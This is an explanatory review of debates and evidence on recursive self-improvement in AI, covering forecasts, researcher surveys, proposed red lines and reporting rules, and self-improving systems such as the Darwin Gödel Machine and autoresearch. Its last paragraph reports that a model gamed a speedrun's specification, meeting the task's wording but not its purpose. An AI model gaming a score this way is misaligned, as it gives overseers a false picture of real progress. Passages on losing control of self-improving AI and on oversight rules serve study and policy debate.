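Chollet still pursues self-improvement as an engineering goal. According to The Decoder, his lab, Ndea, wants to build a system that discovers new abstractions as it solves problems and stores them in a library, so that it improves with experience.

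### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" in their sense even though they transformed society. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They argue that an invention takes effect in steps. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, early users try those out, and organisations eventually rebuild themselves around them. The last step is the slowest. For example, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. It took them 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, which let them arrange the factory around an assembly line.

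Narayanan has since changed how he applies this to RSI. In 2025 the technology publisher O'Reilly quoted him as saying that RSI, if it happened, would not be an exception to these patterns. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul that July, defends the framework "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In the transcript published by the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he gives RSI as an example of what could cause a discontinuity and calls it achievable in the laboratory. He still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but the framework now has an explicit exception that covers the case of most concern to people who fear an explosion.

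Narayanan isn't "losing sleep" over that case because he thinks RSI, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are four separate things, none of which guarantees another. A company could announce RSI when its model had only tried many small changes to its own design and kept those that worked. This process might greatly improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, but he expects it to improve creativity less, which nobody knows how to test well. Other obstacles lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. Models also need to become more reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably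 30% of the time on any task. A business can safely automate work only with the first kind.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that its progress faces strict "speed limits." The argument for slow spread fits AI companies poorly, because they are the first to use their own systems. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude wrote less than 5% of the company's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The share passed 80% in little more than a year. Slow adoption elsewhere may delay AI's effects on hospitals and law firms, but it can't do much to slow a feedback loop inside the company that makes the AI.

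Experiments could slow that loop. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick a productive hypothesis, but each test takes just as long. If one agent goes straight to the best hypothesis 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess, the better agent can be at most nine times faster, however hard the problem. The model assumes that a more intelligent agent can't design quicker tests or learn more from each one, so this limit could be too low. Luuk also found that even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical sciences, and 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but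 the largest are slow. Narayanan's bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine than in AI.

### Improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, want companies to stop trying to remove people from AI research and instead build AI specifically to do research with them. They call this "co-improvement" and think it would be both faster and safer than self-improvement. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and because researchers hit many dead ends before finding the big advances of the past, such as pairing a huge collection of labelled images with a new kind of neural network. It would be safer because people could steer every round of improvement and might catch an AI whose goals had gone wrong. Companies would create tests and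 training data for research skills such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, much as they already do for coding.

Weston and Foerster don't test whether mixed teams are faster, and their argument for speed holds only until AI outpaces people, which they expect it to do "in more and more dimensions". Suppose a round of research takes ten days, five for the people's share and five for the AI's. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the round takes five and a half days and people account for more than 90% of it. A company in a race would then have a strong commercial reason to leave people out, so co-improvement would probably need rules or agreements to last. Even if co-improvement succeeds, Weston and Foerster expect it to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, though they hope people will have guided its development.

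Narayanan also hopes for human–AI "co-superintelligence", but for different reasons. He believes that in most tasks our learning and our tools limit us more than our biology does, so better AI makes people more capable too. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and thinks people can win it with the help of policy and politics.

### Already under way, but gradual

Some people think self-improvement has begun and will stay undramatic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models are becoming central to their own development, but that friction cancels much of the gain. Automated research works best when it has a single number to improve, whereas the best human researchers balance many goals. Companies also have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, and Lambert expects people to keep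 making those decisions.

His third source of friction is that extra agents help less and less. A researcher may get a lot from three or four of them, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, 100 agents make a project about 9.2 times faster, and 1,000 agents make it only 9.9 times faster. The speedup stays below 10 times however many agents are added.

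The policy analyst Dean Ball expects the same process to have much larger effects. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, he predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as agents join it. Lambert could still be right about the pace of progress, because under Amdahl's law the work that agents can't do limits the overall speedup. But if agents acquired enough research taste to do 99% of the work, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress therefore depends on AI continuing to lack the judgement of the best researchers.

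### Commercial interests and the missing "self"

In *Recursive Superintelligence*, the venture-capital firm GV announces that it has co-led a $650 million investment in a start-up of that name, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV reasons that AI is code and can now write code, so it can recursively improve itself.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is similarly suspicious of Anthropic. In November 2026, shortly before the company was due to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, the evaluation organisation METR published a report Anthropic had commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying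 it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the case.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. AI companies also publish things that seem to work against their interests. OpenAI disclosed how often people had to step in to help its agents, and Anthropic warns that full RSI might make it easier for humans to lose control of AI. The warning is weaker evidence of candour than the disclosure, since it also advertises how powerful the product might become. Sceptics may have motives of their own. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The split between company and university researchers over RSI could be due to money or to company staff's access to unreleased models.

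Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He doubts that it could be a set of agents left to themselves, because agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares the result to microphone feedback. At present, staff choose the goals, people produce much of the data and investors pay for the chips. If the "self" is the whole company rather than one model, self-improvement is real but much less remarkable, because any firm that reinvests its profits in research does the same. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The firm's feedback loop would die out without money from elsewhere.

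The useful question is how much AI progress would speed up even with no extra money, chips or staff. Independent researchers can partly answer it by giving agents research problems with no published answers and asking specialists to judge the results. Salvaggio describes one such test, in which agents handled the engineering but did not start again when an approach had clearly failed. Independent researchers can also compare progress with spending. If capabilities keep rising only because research budgets grow exponentially, that is evidence against a self-sustaining loop.

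Outsiders can't work out how much later a company's newest model would have arrived without AI's help. They would need the company's internal records, and even those might not be enough, because compute, staff and AI assistance have all grown at the same time. A company could run a cleaner test by freezing its compute and staff for a year to see whether progress still sped up, but it would risk falling behind its rivals.

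### Modest is not the same as safe

Many of these writers concede that AI could advance quickly or greatly change society. Chollet's model allows for exponential progress at the start. Lambert expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and thinks AI could soon replace most people who work remotely. Narayanan believes today's AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades. He adds that having AI own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI had exactly the goals its makers intended.

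A small speed-up can also cause problems by itself. Suppose a company goes from one new model a year to two, while thorough safety testing still takes eight months. It has to release models before testing is finished, let untested models pile up, or give up some of the extra speed. An agent also doesn't need to be brilliant to do harm. Luuk points out that know-how and access are often enough, so an agent of ordinary ability that controls something important could do more damage than a brilliant one that controls nothing.

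Yet modest forecasts can encourage people to wait. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early for new laws against catastrophic harm from AGI, because laws written now would aim at the wrong targets. AI Futures Project objects to delaying preparation until a risk is immediate. Waiting may lead to better laws if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, but it may leave little time to write any if they are wrong. Some precautions are worth taking either way. Luuk recommends restricting what agents can do without permission. When he added required authorisation steps to a simulated digital task, a highly capable agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

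## What do researchers say when they are asked?

Most of the people quoted so far were arguing for their own views, and few tried to find out how many other researchers agree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier AI company (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might take over AI research, what could hinder this, and what companies and governments should do about it.

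Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 voiced technical doubts about explosive growth. The 20 and the 16 must overlap by at least 11 people, who saw automated AI research as a serious risk despite their doubts about explosive growth.

Their reasons resemble Ord's. Eighteen participants said that automated research would make other AI risks worse, and a company researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry". If every model arrives sooner, the harms that capable models make possible will also arrive sooner. Seventeen feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six worried that whoever automated research first could stay ahead, and six feared that people would lose their jobs or relevance.

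It is less clear what the 20 had in mind when they ranked the risk. Field and colleagues defined the technology as AI "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They kept the definition broad to avoid leading people towards one scenario. They mention but didn't use a stricter definition, which requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. AI was already contributing to developing frontier models in 2025, so one participant might have been rating an extension of existing tools while another was rating a fully recursive system.

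The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. They recruited seven of the 25 participants through papers on RSI and related topics, eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They made a point of including dissenters, and they don't claim to have found a consensus. Because they didn't choose people at random, agreement among 20 of the 25 does not mean that 80% of AI researchers agree.

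### From coding to research

Seventeen participants described much the same path. AI first becomes very good at programming and speeds up everyone's work. It then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and eventually it runs whole projects. One company researcher said, "We first get a model that's really good at coding," and thought such a model would already be most of the way to doing machine-learning research. A professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". The participants disagreed about how long this would take and what would happen afterwards.

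Fifteen of the researchers separated having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others research taste. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce any number of ideas. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance.

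Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, and others as a physical limit that might prevent an explosion. Five participants named data as a constraint. One company researcher thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go, and saw no other obvious limit. Another expected a threshold when models can judge their own answers reliably. People would then no longer need to check those answers, he argued, so the shortage of human time would stop holding back progress.

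These constraints could all hold and research could still accelerate a good deal. A company could first run short of human time, fix that with better models, and then lack compute for experiments. The participants named the constraints without estimating how much each would slow research, so the counts of 11 and 5 are better evidence of which constraints came to mind than of which matter most.

Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The most common answer was better coding. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to train models. Others would look for a model that could train another model on its own, even unreliably. A company researcher used METR's measurements of the longest software tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks would take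 a person. The figure was then one to two hours, and he assumed it would double every four months. At that rate, AI would reach the milestone of a 40-hour task after five doublings, or 20 months, in spring 2027.

Long coding tasks are easy to measure, but success at them may not reveal much about a model's judgement. One researcher at a large technology company said he would take the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at predicting which research ideas would work, especially in areas they had not trained on. Such predictions would test judgement, which 15 participants singled out, better than coding tasks do.

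### Why companies and universities disagree

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth, and more often expected major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But the most confident description of a clear path came from a professor, who imagined an enormous automated search through all the choices that go into training a model and said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One company researcher, meanwhile, thought that change would be gradual and that people would see it coming.

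The two groups also differed in how much they talked about the subject. All the company researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement, and that their leaders encouraged it. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at the top companies worry about automating their own job more than any other. One participant said that a person at a university who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher had the impression that academics avoid the subject because they fear losing funding.

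Participants explained the divide between company researchers and academics in several ways. Company staff work with models before anyone else does, and a former company researcher said that people inside the labs remember earlier objections that turned out to be false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company, and companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Academics remember decades of promises that AI researchers failed to keep, and they have to satisfy reviewers, who reward criticism.

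The four former employees, who had recently left the companies, had mixed views on how clear the path is. This is slight evidence that access to new models doesn't explain the whole gap, because if it did, their views should be much like those of the people who stayed. But four is a small number, and some may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

Views may also differ by country. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Participants with experience of Germany and the United Kingdom also described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. These are impressions from a few people, and Field and colleagues call their conclusions about other countries speculative.

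Concern inside the companies extends beyond the few people interviewed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They also wrote that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. The statement doesn't show what share of staff hold this view, because only people who agreed with it signed. But the signatories were asking for tools that could slow their own employers down, which makes it harder to explain the companies' public statements as marketing alone.

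### Will outsiders see it happen?

Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research or keep them for their own use. The main argument for keeping them was that selling such a model helps rivals catch up. Ten participants also mentioned scarce compute, since a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries.

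Money was also the main reason given for expecting companies to release their models. A start-up founder said that secrecy is less likely than people think, because the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue. Others expected a compromise, in which a company keeps its strongest model and sells smaller ones trained to imitate it.

The counts are unreliable. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal or government use. The detailed results differ: of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected secrecy, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. The abstract also lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, although it came up in only six interviews. The method may be part of the problem. Field alone developed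 the categories for the answers, so nobody tested whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Anthropic's model Claude then classified each person's position on release, the path ahead, the level of risk and red lines. The broad pattern probably holds, but a difference of two or three people between answers means very little.

### Larger surveys and other groups

Field and colleagues summarise two earlier interview studies that were smaller still. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI asked eight researchers about the tasks involved in AI R&D and when AI might manage them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five researchers where the bottlenecks would be if AI had fully automated the work. Neither study focused on risk or on what governments should do.

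In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the feedback-loop argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. A narrow majority thought this argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

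Some researchers objected to how AI Impacts had framed the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who was one of about 20,000 people invited but declined after reading the questions. Some of them told respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. The question about the feedback loop similarly starts from a world where AI does nearly all the research, so a respondent could think that full automation would lead to an explosion and still doubt that full automation will happen. The survey also predates most of the coding agents that companies now use, so it is best read as a record of opinion before RSI became a practical matter.

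A team at University College London asked researchers one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team writes that the answers from more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries suggest that most were not preoccupied with an existential threat. These answers don't necessarily conflict with the 25 interviews, because the researchers were answering different questions. Field's participants spent most of an hour discussing automated AI research before rating its risks, while the London team recorded what came to mind first. Someone worried mainly about misinformation today might still rate RSI as a severe risk if an interviewer brought it up.

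Researchers' opinions may also have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But this is a view about policy, and a researcher could hold it because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting AI to improve itself.

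The disagreement also persisted when people discussed it in person. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that something like an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it now, but differed widely on how likely it was. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

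Toner and colleagues add that new data may not settle the argument, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose that agents take over 90% of the tasks at an AI company and progress speeds up by half. Both groups would have predicted these numbers. People who think the remaining tasks will soon fall to AI as well would see an explosion coming, while people who think those tasks are of a different kind would see the modest gain as proof that those tasks are the bottleneck.

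### Putting numbers on acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify the disagreement with probabilities. They recruited eight people experienced in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on general subjects. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times faster for at least two years before 2029.

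They measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counted as a threefold acceleration if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

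The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that seeing such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups, and on this question it would, although the experts' median hardly moved. The experts may have expected AI to pass that test anyway, or thought that passing it would not speed up progress much. They considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not only when they imagined a panel of specialists agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. Even then, some of the superforecasters did not.

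The groups were much further apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

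There were 18 participants, so these medians could easily change if a few dropped out. METR calls some of the medians fragile and notes that its eight experts do not represent the field. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science.

A much larger forecasting project has approached RSI indirectly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about things that might change if AI began to speed up its own development, such as coding scores, hiring and data centres. The median expert thought the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, although one reader pointed out that this meant solving only five problems,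 because the set contained 15.

Epoch AI checked how well people had predicted AI progress in 2025 and found little evidence that experts underestimate AI and that the boldest forecasts are therefore the best. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. This is partly because forecasters can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about whether high scores will transform research or the economy. Superforecasters are also not always more cautious than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

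### Named forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made one of the boldest forecasts. In a 2026 essay quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, he gave at least a 60% chance that AI R&D would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant an AI powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He cited progress in coding, in tasks such as fine-tuning models, and in having some AI systems manage others. He was less sure that AI could be inventive, and wrote that its best scientific results might reflect mastery of what it had learned.

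Clark's forecast is less extreme than it may sound beside METR's. A company could automate all its research and find that progress was only twice as fast, because it still had to wait for training runs. Both Clark and a forecaster who had ruled out a threefold acceleration would then have been right. Clark's wording will also make his forecast hard to score, because people can argue about whether an AI "could plausibly" do something that no company has tried.

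The same article discusses the critic Arun Rao, who replied that automating pieces of AI research is a long way from running the whole process. He pointed to tests in which models had to recreate large, complex programs and completed none of them. The article calls this weak evidence, because models have repeatedly gone from failing a new test to nearly perfect scores within a few generations. That answers Rao's example better than it answers his argument, because a company can build tests only for the parts of research it knows how to score, and AI is likely to master those parts first.

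In September 2026, Clark joined 21 other researchers in a paper called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta. According to the Korean news report *The Era When AI Develops AI* (Jeong, 2026), they think AI could automate most complex AI research projects that take people months within two years. They warn that losing control of the resulting systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. They want governments to act early for the reason given in the headline of Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

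These 22 researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of technical progress compressed into months. This is much milder than Good's version, in which machines leave human intelligence far behind. It is close to what METR's forecasters were judging, since a threefold acceleration would fit three years of progress into one. Prominent researchers appear to have moved towards the apocalyptic vision, but this may be partly because they use its most famous term for something less extreme.

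| Issue | State of opinion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more of the work of AI research? | Widely agreed | 17 of 25 described a path from coding to research to Field and colleagues |
| Is RSI possible? | Widely agreed | Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed it |
| Are ideas harder to automate than execution? | Common view | 15 of 25 drew the distinction, and many expected ideas to be harder |
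| Will progress speed up greatly or level off? | Split | No consensus at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe |
| Would a large speed-up cause extreme events? | Split | Experts above 18% and superforecasters below 0.5% in METR's pilot |
| Should governments set red lines? | Split | Divided views among the 25, with doubts even among supporters |
| Would progress keep accelerating if compute and staff stopped growing? | Not asked | Neither the 25 interviews nor METR's main question covered it |
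| How far above human ability could the loop go? | Not asked | The interviewers discussed constraints but not a ceiling |

The two unasked questions are central to the dispute between the apocalyptic and modest visions. For instance, a threefold acceleration would have counted under the main question even if it came from companies spending far more on chips, though METR's forecasters thought that unlikely.

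### Reporting rules and red lines

Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured policies based on transparency. They usually suggested that companies report how much of their AI research they have automated and reveal more about the models they use only internally. Support may be weaker than this implies. The prepared questions covered ways of reducing risk in general and red lines in particular, but not transparency. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without prompting. Nobody had to say how much a company should disclose if the information would help its competitors. Agreement is likely to break down over that question, as it did when Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, an episode Salvaggio criticised.

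Toner and colleagues also recommend more transparency, even though they doubt that data will resolve the underlying dispute. The public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on automated research. Without better information, a large acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until its models were in use.

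The 22 researchers go further. As Jeong describes their proposals, companies would have to report how automated their research is, and regulators would station supervisors inside them. If a company failed to meet safety standards, its AI development could be cut back or paused. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that it should be possible to slow down frontier development worldwide or halt it for a while. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on the tools this would require. These proposals would create ways to slow development without deciding in advance when to use them.

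Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit, set in advance, that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. Participants were divided on whether this would work. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple public rule is crude but hard to bend. Another thought a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. A current company researcher thought AI might automate research without much happening, which would make today's limits look "pretty silly". Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intolerable surveillance.

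The hardest problem was where to draw the red line. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. A threshold score on a particular test is easy to check, but a company could reach it without being near an intelligence explosion, or get near one without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but there is no agreed way to measure it. One existing proposal, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, is that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Even this leaves open whether a manager must approve each change or could approve a year of unsupervised work in advance.

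Any law against RSI would face the same problem. According to the magazine Reason, US Representative Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress in November 2026. If the law used the broad meaning of RSI, in which AI contributes to building more capable AI, it would cover what every frontier company does now. One of Field's participants noted that it might also cover a compiler, a program that translates and optimises other programs. If the law used Anthropic's definition, in which a system develops its successor with full autonomy, it would prohibit nothing that exists today. A company could also comply indefinitely by having one engineer approve each stage, even if that engineer no longer understood the work.

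Lawmakers could try a definition in between, such as a maximum share of code that AI may write. But people were still setting Anthropic's priorities when AI's share of its code passed 80% in May 2026, so that share is a poor measure of who is in control. A limit on uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it, would track the danger more closely. One participant named a tenfold gain for AI researchers as a milestone to watch for. At present only the companies can measure uplift, so governments would need to introduce reporting rules before they could enforce such a limit.

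## How far have AI systems got in improving AI without people?

Researchers have built many systems that improve some part of an AI without a person approving each change. In nearly all of them, a language model repeatedly proposes changes, a program scores each result, and the system keeps the changes that score well enough. Four of the best-known systems differ mainly in what they change.

| System | What changes | What judges a change | What stays fixed |
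|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | Scores on two sets of programming problems | The language model, the problems and part of the search procedure |
| AlphaEvolve | A program for a task that a person sets | A scoring program that a person supplies | The language models and the goal |
| Autoresearch | The code that trains a small language model | The small model's error after a short training run | The agent doing the research and the measure of error |
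| AIDE² | The tools and instructions of an automated experimenter | Scores on separate benchmarks | The language model and the rule for keeping changes |

### Four working systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and other parts that let the model act. Jenny Zhang and her co-workers started with one simple agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent looks at problems it failed to solve and edits its own harness. The system then scores the new agent on programming problems to decide whether to keep it. The archive branches, so an agent with a mediocre score can still become the ancestor of a good one. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help,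 but it uses test scores instead of proofs.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Editing a harness is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at improving itself. To check this, the team ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and it reached 39%. This suggests that roughly a third of the gain came from a better improver, though two runs can differ by luck. The result is a small but real case of recursive improvement, but the language model inside the agent never changed, and a harness mostly brings out abilities that the model already has.

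AlphaEvolve needs a person to supply a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, and the best versions become the starting point for further edits. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because the calculation is a small part of the whole. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of that size. AlphaEvolve doesn't get better at finding better programs during a run. It can improve indirectly when a newer Gemini model suggests the edits, but Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of improvement takes months.

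Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text more accurately. Karpathy left it running for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent itself did not get better at research during the run, and the model it was training was far too small to replace it.

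AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026, has two loops. The inner one runs experiments, much as Karpathy's does. The outer one changes the tools and instructions that the inner one uses, and keeps the changes that score better. The outer loop therefore improves a system that itself makes improvements, and Weco called the result the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the cases in which agents have beaten human experts at a task with a fixed measure of success.

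Improving a harness is harder without such a measure. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 logs of another agent's failed trial runs and asked it to change the harness to prevent these failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules around, but the changes didn't seem to address the underlying problems.

### Records and what they measure

Karpathy's loop resembles the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked without help on one part of the contest, trying to improve the optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in just under nine days. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol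 36%.

These figures support both optimism and caution about automated research. After one day, GPT-5.5 had closed about 8% of the gap and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, about 19%, so newer models are much better at this. But Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the first day and needed more than a week for the rest. How well agents compare with people also depends on the human baseline. In May 2026 Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten the baseline it was using then, but none of the 18 models has matched the human record.

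The kind of idea behind a record also matters. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, separates shallow contributions from deep ones and gives Muon as an example of a deep one. Muon, an optimizer that came out of original human research on the speedrun in October 2024, cut the training time by 21%. The post also describes TTT-Discover, an AI method that made a component of the protein-structure program AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Many such gains could add up, but it is much less certain that they would keep coming without occasional deep contributions like Muon.

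An agent can also exploit a fixed score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip as fast as possible. As the title indicates, Fable 5 set a record and also gamed the specification, meaning it satisfied the wording of the task but not its purpose.

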